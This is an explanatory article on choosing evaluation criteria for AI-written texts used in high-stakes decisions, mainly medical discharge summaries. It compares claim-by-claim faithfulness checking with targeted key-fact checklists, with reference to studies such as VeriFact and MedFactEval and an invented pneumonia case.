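# Choosing criteria to judge AI outputs used in high-stakes decisions

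## The choice an evaluator faces

Language models now draft many of the documents that professionals act on, including hospital discharge summaries, consultation notes, and digests of interviews or company filings. Evaluating such a document means judging it against stated criteria, which someone has to choose. The evaluator may be a hospital deciding whether to buy a system, a company testing its own product, a regulator, or a researcher. Different evaluators choose different criteria, and the same document can do well on one set and badly on another.

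In an invented case, a woman leaves hospital after treatment for pneumonia, and a language model drafts the discharge summary that the next doctor will use to take over her care. The summary contains 20 claims. Her medical record supports 19 of them, and the other gives the wrong date for a chest X-ray. The next doctor needs to know that she had pneumonia, that she now takes a blood thinner, and that she is allergic to penicillin. All three facts are in her record, but the summary leaves out the allergy.

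An evaluator who counts supported claims gives this summary 19 out of 20, or 95%, while one who looks for the three facts gives it two out of three. Including the allergy would barely change the 95%, since 20 correct claims out of 21 is 95.2%. Correcting the X-ray date without mentioning the allergy would raise the score to 100%, and the next doctor could still prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

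The patient is fictional, but this kind of error is common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports on an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which turn consultations into clinical notes. Of 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, and the largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Fox works for an evaluation company, which has an interest in such findings.

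### Basic terms

The *source* is the material an output should represent. In the invented case, this is the medical record; in other cases, it might be an interview transcript or a company filing. The *output* is the AI-written text being judged, here the discharge summary.

What counts as the source is not always obvious. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split physicians' discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 separate facts. The model found direct support for only 18.8% of them in the notes from earlier in the stay. The rest are not necessarily wrong, because a physician writing a discharge summary also records decisions made that day, such as a change of medication or a follow-up plan, and may draw on conversations that nobody wrote up. An evaluator who treats the earlier notes as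 the whole source would therefore mark most of a competent physician's summary as unsupported.

A *commission error* is a claim in the output that the source contradicts or does not support, such as the wrong X-ray date. Many authors call this a hallucination. An *omission* is something the source establishes and the output leaves out, such as the allergy. Evaluators find commission errors by checking the output against the source, and omissions by checking the source against the output. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors do both for 450 AI-written notes, which a scribe vendor's staff had generated by running 25 consultations through 18 different set-ups. The doctors checked 12,999 note sentences against the transcripts and marked 191 (1.47%) as hallucinations. They checked 49,590 transcript sentences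 against the notes and marked 1,712 (3.45%) as omitted. The percentages have different denominators, so the counts are more useful to compare. The doctors found 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions, where a major error is one that could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often with weights, for scoring an output. A rubric for the invented case might award one point for the diagnosis, one for the blood thinner and three for the allergy. The summary would then earn two points out of five.

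An *LLM judge* is a large language model that an evaluator prompts to score or check another model's output. The judge prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) follows a common design. The judge receives a source document and one sentence from a summary, and must answer whether the source supports every factual claim in that sentence, answering no when in doubt. A judge checking the invented summary this way could catch the X-ray date but would miss the allergy, because no sentence mentions it.

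*Kappa* measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance alone would produce. Researchers use it to find out whether two experts scoring the same outputs apply the criteria alike, as in *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. Suppose two doctors sort 100 omissions into serious and minor, and agree on 80. If each calls half of them serious, chance alone would give agreement on 50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. For a real example, Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same clinical details without a written rubric, and the pair reached a kappa of 0.177. Two models grading from a rubric reached 0.662. Not all of that improvement is necessarily due to the rubric, since the comparison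 also changed the pair of models and the set of details.

### When a decision is high-stakes

For the purpose of choosing criteria, a decision is high-stakes if a mistake can do serious or irreversible harm and the person deciding often cannot check the output against its source.

The invented case meets both. A severe reaction to penicillin can kill. The next doctor could in principle check the record, but according to *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, one in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record about as long as *Moby Dick*, some 206,000 words. A doctor who needs a summary probably doesn't have time to read that much. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, identify a further risk in clinical settings, automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.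 An official who decides an asylum claim from the summary of a long interview can be in much the same position as the doctor.

If a reader has the source at hand and habitually checks it, a flawed output mostly wastes time. Otherwise, any checking has to happen before the output reaches the reader, and the evaluator's criteria determine what that checking covers.

### Two halves of faithfulness

Evaluators who compare an output with its source can ask whether the source supports what the output contains, and whether the output has kept what the source contains. In the simplest form, each answer is a fraction:

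support = supported claims in the output / all claims in the output

retention = source facts kept in the output / source facts that should be there

Support is easier to define than retention because the output itself supplies the list of claims. For retention, someone has to decide which facts the output should include, and a summary can't include them all. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) uses data from hospital admissions with notes averaging about 18,400 tokens (words or pieces of words). Physicians' narratives of those admissions averaged 207 tokens, roughly a ninetieth of the length, and the physicians presumably left out most of the other material on purpose.

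An output can score well on support and poorly on completeness. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had human annotators check summaries of documents ranging from news reports to medical papers. On the English documents, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 86% and 89% for support, but only between 50% and 55% for completeness, which was measured against a list of essential facts from each document. Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores are dated, but the gap shows how much a summary can leave out even when nearly all its sentences are supported. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same point. An LLM judge scored 103 summaries, and its scores for completeness and faithfulness had a correlation of only 0.26,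 where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Noise in the judge's scores could explain some of that weakness.

Authors disagree about how much of this the word "faithfulness" covers. Min and colleagues use it for support alone, as does *Averaging Bias*. The reviewers' instructions in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) make the same distinction but use the word "factuality". Reviewers are told to score it independently of completeness, so a very short answer can earn a high mark if everything in it is right. Croxford and colleagues include both halves, since the faithfulness questions in their review ask whether a text has preserved the content of its source.

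Some criteria fall in between. The scoring instructions in *HumaniBench* (2025) count an omission against faithfulness only if it misrepresents the source or leaves the reader with an implicit falsehood. Whether the missing allergy counts would then depend on whether a doctor takes silence to mean "no known allergies", which evaluators could reasonably disagree about. The clinicians who marked up summaries for Adams and colleagues could label missing details, but only for something the summary already mentioned, such as a drug with no reason given for its use, so they would probably have missed an allergy that the summary left out entirely.

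Faithfulness to a source is different from factuality, which often means truth about the world, whatever the source contains. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine. A summary saying the regulator rejected the vaccine is unfaithful to the article, whereas the paper's other example, the assertion that Thomas Edison invented the internet, is factually false. If the woman's record listed the wrong allergy, a summary that copied the mistake would be faithful but untrue. Researchers also call a model's written reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. This usage, which *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) records alongside the more common one, does not concern whether a summary matches a medical record.

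From here on, *support* and *retention* refer to the two halves. *Broad faithfulness* means both together, measured over the whole content regardless of the output's purpose.

### What evaluators of medical summaries measure

Medicine has scored this kind of text the longest, and had rubrics for doctors' notes well before language models wrote any. Croxford and colleagues describe three: SaferDx, a 12-question survey for finding missed diagnoses; the PDQI-9, which rates a note on nine criteria; and Revised-IDEA, a four-item check on clinical reasoning. All three give weight to whether the writer left out relevant diagnoses or the findings that support them.

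The same review, which drew on 130 papers read in full, sorts human evaluators' criteria for text written by language models into seven families. The right-hand column below applies each family to the invented case.

| Family | What evaluators ask | The invented summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Does any information not follow from the source? | Flags the X-ray date |
| Omission | Is anything missing that a medical professional would have included? | Flags the allergy |
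| Revision | How much editing does the text need to reach a set standard? | One correction, one insertion |
| Faithfulness/confidence | Does the text preserve the source's content, and its degree of certainty? | Flags the allergy, and probably the date |
| Bias/harm | Could the text harm a patient, or does it reflect bias? | Should flag the allergy, if the evaluator notices the gap |
| Groundedness | How good is the source-based evidence and the reasoning from it? | May flag the date |
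| Fluency | Is the text coherent, readable and grammatical? | Flags nothing |

How an evaluator turns answers into a score also matters. Croxford and colleagues list yes-or-no answers, graded scales, counts and proportions, edit distance, and schemes that add points for good features and subtract them for bad ones. The invented summary fails a yes-or-no question about omissions. But its edit distance, usually the number of characters someone must insert, delete or change to correct a text, is small, because adding "Allergic to penicillin." takes only 23 characters.

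Individual studies combine the families of criteria differently. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians testing an AI scribe reported accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, four items picked for their relevance to patient safety. *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* used coherence, factual consistency, comprehensiveness and harmfulness, and its researchers had to define types of error themselves because the field had no standard definitions.

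*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared physicians' notes with a model's on six criteria, each rated on a five-point scale. The physicians' notes scored higher on all six, but the size of the gap depended on the criterion. It was 0.16 points on completeness (4.16 against 4.00), 0.44 on patient safety, and 0.64 on readability. A hospital that had asked only about completeness would have concluded that the model was nearly as good as its doctors.

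Some of this variety is deliberate. In *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) argue that medical fields differ too much in their priorities for a universal quality assessment to be feasible. For example, a summary of a radiology report must keep the site and size of a finding, while a cancer patient's discharge summary must keep the tumour stage and the treatment. But this variety makes results from different studies hard to compare. The same team cites published hallucination rates for medical summaries ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on task difficulty and how the researchers measured them.

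An evaluator can take three broad approaches to choosing criteria. The first is to check every claim in the output against the source and assess how much of the source's content the output preserves. The second is to check a small set of targeted criteria, such as whether the output contains the *key facts* that experts say are required for its case and purpose. The third is to run a *decision test*, which compares the decisions people make from the output with those they make from the source.

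## The case for checking everything an output says

An evaluator who checks every claim in an output doesn't have to know what the output is for. Supporters of broad faithfulness consider this its main advantage, because people often use documents for purposes the writers didn't foresee. The pneumonia patient's discharge summary goes first to the doctor taking over her care, who has little use for the date of her chest X-ray. But a radiologist comparing that X-ray with a later one might need the date, and so might an insurer. An evaluator working only from a list of key facts written for the doctor would have no reason to check the date. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* also raises the concern that clinicians may reuse a summary at later appointments or in new documents, so small inaccuracies can persist and accumulate.

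Checking everything an output says can also serve many readers with one procedure. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) describes discharge summaries as documents for billing and compliance as well as for the clinicians who treat the patient next. Separate criteria for each group of readers would produce separate scores, with no obvious way to combine them.

The source also gives evaluators an external standard. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) argue that the truth of a statement should depend on a source that the text's users trust, not on a single global truth. In a hospital, that source is the medical record, which existed before the output and wasn't written to suit the test. Two evaluators who disagree about a claim can check the record.

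Checking support also spares evaluators from deciding in advance what matters, which experts find hard to agree on. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had human experts judge whether facts in summaries of cancer research were faithful to the source. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.36 and 0.43, depending on the type of summary. When they ranked three versions of a summary by relevance, kappa was only 0.11, even though the researchers had deliberately made two of the three worse. The tasks differ, so the kappas aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that support is easier to agree on than relevance.

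### From text to score

The usual method comes from *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues checked AI-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. It has four steps.

The evaluator first splits the output into *atomic claims*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Suppose the invented discharge summary includes the sentence "A chest X-ray on 3 March confirmed pneumonia, and she now takes apixaban, a blood thinner." A language model might split it into four claims:

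- She had a chest X-ray on 3 March.
- A chest X-ray confirmed pneumonia.
- She takes apixaban.
- Apixaban is a blood thinner.

If only the date in a sentence is wrong, an evaluator who judges whole sentences must either fail the sentence or call it partly supported, a label that different people apply differently. Checking each claim separately isolates the error. In biographies written by ChatGPT, sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

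The next step is to find the parts of the source that bear on each claim, because a long record is hard to search in full every time. VeriFact (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking text about patients, splits the medical record into facts as well and stores them in a searchable database. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 facts with similar meaning or wording. Of the settings the researchers varied, the number of facts retrieved mattered most, and accuracy was still rising at 50.

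An LLM judge then reads the claim alongside the retrieved passages and gives a verdict, which in the simplest version is either "supported" or "not supported".

Finally, the evaluator calculates support by dividing the number of supported claims by the total number of claims. The example sentence scores 3/4 if the record or the judge's instructions allow the general statement about apixaban. To score a whole system, the evaluator averages over many outputs, leaving out cases where the model declined to answer.

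Min, Krishna and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula. Whether the source supports a claim must be beyond debate, every claim must matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source must not conflict or overlap. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies and Wikipedia, which is partly why the researchers chose that material, but less well for medical records. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps all three.

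Checking each claim separately also shows which parts of an output need correcting. The system in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* splits an AI-written answer into claims, rewrites the ones it marks as false, and checks them again, for up to three rounds.

### Entailment models and recall

Some evaluators use an *entailment model* to reach the verdicts. Such a model estimates whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Munnangi and colleagues give the example of a radiology finding, "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan", which entails "There is a pleural effusion on the left side." (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.)

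One well-known metric of this type, SummaC, compares each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the source. In its simplest form, the evaluator keeps the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence and averages the results:

score = average over summary sentences of (highest probability that a source sentence entails it)

If a summary's two sentences have best matches of 0.9 and 0.3, the summary scores their average, 0.6. A sentence that combines facts from several notes can score badly because no single source sentence entails all of it. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of faithfulness metrics, reports that entailment models tend to penalise kinds of paraphrasing and combining that were absent from their training data. They are also less reliable when the type of text changes, for example from news to dialogue.

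The same test can run in the opposite direction to measure retention. Munnangi and colleagues use a pair of measures from an earlier method called DocLens. Fact precision is the same fraction as support, with entailment deciding each claim. Fact recall counts sentences of the source instead:

fact recall = source sentences that the claims entail / all source sentences

They also calculated a weighted version of recall, in which a sentence counts for more if it contains more facts, and a fragment such as a stray number counts for nothing. They applied these measures to lists of facts that language models had extracted from clinical notes. On hospital discharge summaries, GPT-4o's lists had a precision of 97.0% but a recall of 79.0%, or 86.9% with weighting. On notes about medical procedures, the weighting changed the ranking, moving another model, o1-mini, from just behind GPT-4o to just ahead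 on the combined measure.

Recall suits this task because a list of facts should cover the whole note, whereas a summary should leave some facts out. Suppose the pneumonia patient's record contains 1,800 facts. Her summary, with its 19 supported claims, retains about 1.06% of them. Adding either her allergy or what she had for lunch would raise that to 1.11%. For recall to be useful, someone must first choose which facts the summary should include, so broad faithfulness avoids judgments about importance only when it measures whether claims are supported.

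### How well VeriFact agrees with doctors

The most detailed test of claim-by-claim checking in medicine is the study of VeriFact. Chung and colleagues took the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. For each patient they had two accounts of the hospital stay, one from the physician's discharge summary and one that a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote from the notes. They split both into whole sentences and, separately, into atomic claims, which gave 13,290 statements. (The dataset that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, released to match the published paper has 13,070.)

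VeriFact gives each statement one of three verdicts:

- *Supported*: the record fully supports the statement.
- *Not Supported*: the record contradicts the statement or supports only part of it.
- *Not Addressed*: the record does not mention the matter. The statement may be an invention, or it may be new information that a clinician wants to add.

VeriFact checked an AI-written account of a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection and marked 27 claims Supported, two Not Supported and one Not Addressed. One of the Not Supported claims was that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, they had intubated him for a procedure.

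To test these verdicts, three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total. The majority label became the reference answer. When all three disagreed, which happened on 478 statements, additional physicians decided the label, by discussion if necessary. The table gives the results for the system's best settings.

| Text | Unit | Clinicians with one another | VeriFact with the reference answer |
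|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| AI-written | Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Physician-written | Atomic claims | 73.3% | 79.2%, with the two negative verdicts merged |
| Physician-written | Sentences | 66.6% | 78.5%, with the two negative verdicts merged |

Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks AI-written text about as well as an individual clinician. The comparison somewhat favours VeriFact. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual errors, so a clinician would probably also agree with it more often than with a single colleague. The two lower rows are even harder to compare because the clinicians' figures use all three verdicts. Agreement is lower on physicians' own text because the physicians knew things that were not in the available notes. The researchers expect the same problem when a doctor adds such information to an AI draft.

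Overall agreement also depends heavily on claims with nothing wrong with them. For atomic claims from AI-written text that at least one clinician had marked Not Supported, agreement between clinicians was 34.0%, or 0.09 after correction for chance on a scale similar to kappa. Selecting claims that somebody objected to necessarily lowers agreement, but agreement would have stayed high if all three clinicians had usually spotted the same errors. If the 34% is an average over pairs of clinicians, it is close to the one-third that results when one clinician objects to a claim and the other two accept it. The assumption that nobody would dispute whether a claim is supported therefore looks weakest for the claims an evaluator most wants to catch.

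In the preprint, one Llama model wrote the AI accounts, split the text and judged the claims, so its mistakes at one stage could recur at another. For the published version, the researchers tested judges from several other model families, including Gemma and Qwen. The records still come from one hospital, mostly from intensive care, and date from 2001 to 2012.

### What the flagged errors turn out to be

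A support score can also be hard to interpret without reading the flagged claims. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* concerns an app in which patients record symptoms, medication, weight and mood. Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarised these entries for clinicians, and a Mistral model judged 103 of the summaries. Employees of the company that makes the app wrote the study.

Mean faithfulness was 0.944 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most summaries had a perfect score, but 23 scored below 1 and must have averaged about 0.75 to produce that mean. The researchers reviewed all 23 by hand and found few wholesale inventions. The errors included wrong dates, a wrong body weight, and symptoms described as "improving" or "resolved" without enough evidence. One summary listed a chemotherapy appointment as upcoming when the patient had already attended it. A check limited to a short list of key facts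 could easily miss errors like these, so they support the case for checking everything.

Other deductions had nothing to do with the patient's data. The judge lowered the faithfulness score when the model ignored an instruction to name the patient in every sentence. The paper is inconsistent about how often this happened, first attributing "a smaller subset" of the errors to ignored instructions and then concluding that such lapses were the most common cause. It gives no count for either kind of error, so a reader can't tell how many of the 23 summaries would have misinformed a clinician.

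At least one of the example errors is doubtful. The judge faulted a summary for giving the date of an assessment as 21 November when the data had 21 November 2025, though only the year was missing. That summary scored 0.75, the same as the one with the wrong chemotherapy appointment.

### The same text, split differently

The score's denominator is the number of claims, so the score depends on how a model splits the text. Munnangi and colleagues had four language models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems. On discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence, 2.6 times as many as Llama 3 8B, which produced 0.60. GPT-4o produced 1.30 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.98.

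In the invented case, a fine split gives 20 claims with one error, so 95% are correct. A model that splits the same summary 2.6 times more coarsely would find about eight claims, and the same error would lower the score to 7/8, or 87.5%. An evaluator could mistake that gap for a difference in quality between two summaries.

A gap of this size is close to a worst case, because Llama 3 8B, a small model, skipped much of the content of long notes and sometimes got stuck repeating itself. The ratio between o1-mini and GPT-4o was only about 1.2, which would change the 95% by roughly one percentage point. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be more consistent. An evaluator comparing systems can remove most of the problem by using the same model and prompt to split every output.

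This won't help with claims that the splitting model leaves out, since nobody checks them. When medical experts reviewed 20 of the fact lists, only one included everything in its note. Splitting can also create errors. Chung and colleagues describe a summary in which a group of tests, including a heart ultrasound, had shown no sign of heart or lung problems or of infection around the eye. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which that test can't show.

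### When the record is wrong

VeriFact treats everything in a patient's record as true, but Chung and colleagues point out that records contain misdiagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text copied from earlier notes. They add that a mistake can remain in old notes after a clinician corrects it in a new one.

Suppose an early note lists the pneumonia patient as having no known allergies, and a nurse records the penicillin allergy two days later. If the search retrieves only the early note, a summary with the claim "no known allergies" passes the check. If it retrieves both, the judge has to determine which note is correct. VeriFact supplies the date of each note, but its results barely changed when the researchers altered how they ordered and dated the facts. They suspect that the judge made little use of the timing.

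A summary can get a high support score by accurately repeating a mistake in the record, so the next doctor can't use the score to judge whether the record was right. Supporters can reply that the summary isn't at fault and that the hospital should correct the record. That is a sensible way to assign responsibility when comparing AI systems, but it doesn't help the patient.

When a source is incomplete, helpful additions can lower the score. Stenzl and colleagues used the same measure on AI-written scientific summaries and human-written summaries for the general public. The scientific summaries scored 88.9% for faithfulness and the public ones 61.6%. The researchers think the human writers had probably added background to help lay readers, as the invented summary does when it explains what apixaban is. The two groups of summaries covered different papers, and the check used only titles and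 abstracts, while the human writers may have read the full text. Even so, the result weakens the claim that one measure can serve every reader, since an explanation that a patient needs may count as an error.

### Automatic checks in unfamiliar settings

Evaluators often choose a metric because it worked well on news articles or medical notes, then apply it to something else. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tested this practice on AI-written hotel highlights for the travel site trivago. The stakes there are low, since a bad error means a disappointed guest or a request for compensation.

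For 120 highlights, the researchers compared each metric's score with the share of human annotators who saw an error. Counting the words a highlight shared with the hotel's description gave a correlation of 0.63. A recent entailment model reached 0.67, but an older one reached only 0.08. An evaluator who chose the older model because entailment models have a good reputation would have learned almost nothing from its scores.

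LLM judges were also unreliable at marking the exact words in error. GPT-4o marked 556 passages and often gave nonsensical reasons, while two sets of human annotators each marked about 320 in the same text. Another model, o3-mini, marked far too few, although those it marked were accurate. Newer models may do better. The human annotations were also poor, as only 24% of the annotators passed the study's attention checks.

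Word overlap probably wouldn't work in medicine. Hotel highlights are short and tend to reuse the description's wording, and the researchers warn that negation easily confuses the method. "Allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" share almost every word. A metric needs to be tested on the kind of text it will be used to judge. Munnangi and colleagues did this for clinical notes, comparing GPT-4o's entailment verdicts with experts' on 1,036 pairs of texts. GPT-4o found 96% of the pairs that the experts considered entailed, and 86% of its positive verdicts matched the experts'.

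### Short outputs and equal weights

A system can raise its support score by writing less, as Min, Krishna and colleagues acknowledge. They found more errors in later parts of the biographies, so cutting off the end would have improved the scores. In the cancer study, longer summaries scored slightly lower for faithfulness, with a very weak correlation of about −0.1, and higher for completeness, with a correlation of around 0.4.

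The standard remedy is to report recall as well, or to combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is low if either one is low. Measuring recall for a summary again requires a list of the facts it should contain, and LLM judges are much less reliable at noticing missing facts than at checking the ones that are there.

Treating all claims as equal is a more basic problem. In the 20-claim summary, a wrong X-ray date and a wrong dose of blood thinner would each lower the score by five percentage points. Many supporters of broad checking accept this objection and propose grading the errors after finding them. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark called FaithBench, which labels inconsistencies as "unwanted", "questionable" or "benign". Schmidtová and colleagues took 60 passages that annotators had marked as errors in the hotel highlights and graded their likely effect on the business.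 They found no real error in 32, low impact in 13, medium impact in 13 and high impact in two. A plain count would have given the two serious errors the same weight as the other 58 passages.

Grading can also be automated. Stenzl and colleagues had GPT-4o make subtle, moderate or contradictory changes to facts, and the scores from a panel of language models fell as the changes became more severe. But these scores measure how far a claim departs from the source, which can differ from how much harm it does. For example, changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg is a small edit that could be fatal.

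Grading errors by harm requires someone to know what the reader will do with the output. This brings back the judgment about importance that checking everything was supposed to avoid, but only after the check is done. The evaluator can therefore still find a serious error that nobody had thought to look for.

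## The case for a few criteria aimed at the output's purpose

Supporters of targeted criteria want someone to decide what matters before anyone checks the output. For the pneumonia patient, a doctor would list her diagnosis, her blood thinner and her allergy, and the evaluator would check only for those.

The main argument is that some errors have worse consequences than others. The missing allergy, for example, could harm the patient more than the wrong X-ray date. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* that VeriFact, the claim-checking system, does not identify which facts matter most for a particular patient.

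Supporters also expect people and LLM judges to agree more often on specific questions than on overall quality, and they expect a failed criterion to show developers what to fix.

### Specific questions instead of an overall mark

Two doctors are more likely to agree on whether a summary mentions a penicillin allergy than on whether it is good, since one may want it short and the other thorough. LLM judges have a similar difficulty with overall scores. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) argues that combining many qualities into a single number makes the score harder to reproduce and hides the reasons for it. It is easier for a judge to give a verdict on a single criterion.

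*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a test of this idea called CheckEval. When yes-or-no questions replaced graded ratings, average agreement among 12 LLM judges rose by 0.45, where 1 would be full agreement. That figure is raw agreement, which in a separate audit of 21 LLM judges was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The CheckEval result supports yes-or-no questions, but the gain could look different after that correction.

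### How MedFactEval works

MedFactEval applies targeted criteria to discharge summaries. Grolleau and colleagues randomly selected 30 general medicine patients who had stayed at Stanford's hospital for 2 to 14 days. For each patient, one or more senior physicians read the discharge summary written by a human colleague and picked three facts that a good summary must include. They could start from a language model's suggestions and edit or discard them. One of the 90 facts was that a patient would return the following week to have a small skin cancer removed from the right cheek.

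Language models then wrote new summaries from the admission notes and progress notes. A "jury" of ten LLM judges read each summary and decided by majority vote whether it included each key fact, with each judge giving a short justification. The jury also voted on whether anything in the summary contradicted the fact. It flagged one summary that said a patient had started apixaban, when doctors had switched the patient to it from another blood thinner, fondaparinux. A doctor who didn't know about the switch might not ask whether the first drug had failed.

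To test the jury, seven physicians read 60 of the summaries, two for each patient, and marked each key fact as present or absent. Their majority vote became the reference answer. For the 30 summaries GPT-4o produced, the jury's kappa with this reference was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92). A single physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 0.67.

The researchers set out to show that the jury was at most 0.10 worse than a single physician. The jury did 0.15 better (interval −0.01 to 0.29), which clearly met that standard, though the two could still be equally good. The result was weaker for summaries by a second model, DeepSeek-R1. The jury reached 0.75 there, only 0.02 better than a physician, and the interval (−0.11 to 0.15) extended slightly beyond the permitted margin. The study also compared a group's vote with individual physicians' judgments. Grolleau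 and colleagues found that the full jury agreed with the physicians considerably better than any single member did, so an evaluator who uses one LLM judge shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

### What the kappa of 0.81 validates

The jury and the physicians both judged whether a summary contained a given fact, so the kappa shows that LLM judges can detect a listed fact about as reliably as a physician can. It doesn't measure whether the list contained the right facts, because the seven physicians never voted on that. The jury might have scored just as well on a list of facts irrelevant to the patient's care.

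The list may give too little weight to follow-up. Of the 90 key facts, 46 concerned diagnoses, 36 concerned changes in management, three were classed as "other", and only five were follow-up actions, so at least 25 of the 30 patients had none. Yet the next doctor often needs a discharge summary to learn what remains to be done, such as repeating a blood test or checking for a biopsy result. A system that omitted every follow-up action would lose at most 5.6 percentage points. The physicians may have had good reasons for their choices, since three facts per patient leave little room and a new diagnosis often matters more than an appointment. But a hospital mainly worried about missed follow-up would learn little from this benchmark.

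The facts also came from human-written summaries, which contain errors. If the physician who discharged the pneumonia patient had forgotten to mention the allergy, a colleague choosing key facts from that summary would probably not have listed it either.

Dua and colleagues found that physicians' summaries also contain much that is missing from the earlier notes. A language model working only from those notes couldn't include it, so part of a low score may reflect gaps in the notes rather than in the model's work. Comparisons between models are less affected because all of them worked from the same notes.

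Grolleau and colleagues accept that the choice of facts is subjective. They consider this an advantage because it lets physicians focus the evaluation on what they think is critical. They intend MedFactEval to be used alongside other methods.

### The same trial for three readers

Different readers may need different facts from the same source. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had three language models each summarise 200 clinical trials for clinicians, patients, and payers such as insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. The trials covered cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes.

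Williams describes what a faithful summary should get right for each audience:

| Reader | Decision | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Whether to prescribe | Effectiveness, side effects, dosing, which patients the trial included |
| Patient | Whether to consent to treatment | Risks compared with benefits, no unsupported claims, no wording that plays down harm |
| Payer | Whether to cover the treatment | The trial's main outcomes, statistical significance, comparison with alternatives |

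A summary that omits the dose could be adequate for a payer but unsafe for a clinician. One that gives a confidence interval without explaining it could satisfy a payer but mean nothing to a patient. A single list of key facts would be inadequate for at least one of these readers unless it included everything each of them needs.

The study doesn't show that separate criteria work better, because Williams didn't use them in the scoring. One annotator rated 51 examples, using the same six dimensions for every audience. These included factual accuracy, coverage of outcomes and reporting of risks, but neither dosing nor patient selection had its own dimension. Scores were similar across the three audiences, which is unsurprising if the scoring didn't capture most of the differences between them.

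The source also lacked information for some of these needs. The models received seven fields from each trial's registry entry, none of them specifically for side effects or eligibility rules. A summary could report these faithfully only if another field mentioned them. An evaluator who writes criteria from the reader's needs would notice this gap before running the test.

### Where the criteria come from

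For outputs that all do much the same job, one checklist may be enough. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) evaluates summaries of civil rights lawsuits with 26 items that legal experts designed for an earlier benchmark. The items include the filing date, the parties, the remedies sought and the terms of any settlement. A language model extracts the information for each item from the AI-written summary and from an expert's summary of the same case, then compares the two. An item with one value, such as a filing date, scores 1 if the two values match, 0.5 if one contains the other, and 0 if they differ. Items with several values, such as court rulings, can earn partial credit.

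The overall checklist score is an F1 calculated from all the values together, so an item with ten values counts for more than an item with one, whatever its legal importance. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts outside the checklist, with an average of 6.8 per summary, so they score those facts separately and include them in the content score. On average, these extra facts make up about 11% of that score, matching their share of the experts' text.

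In Gavel, asking specific questions made language models more reliable evaluators, but it helped less when the possible answers were hard to tell apart. When five models rated how closely a summary's writing style matched an expert's, their agreement with human raters was close to chance (kappa between −0.01 and 0.16). They did better at matching items with several values, with F1 scores of at least 0.80 against human judgments. But when they had to decide whether two single values were equal or different, or whether one contained the other, they were right only 57% to 74% of the time.

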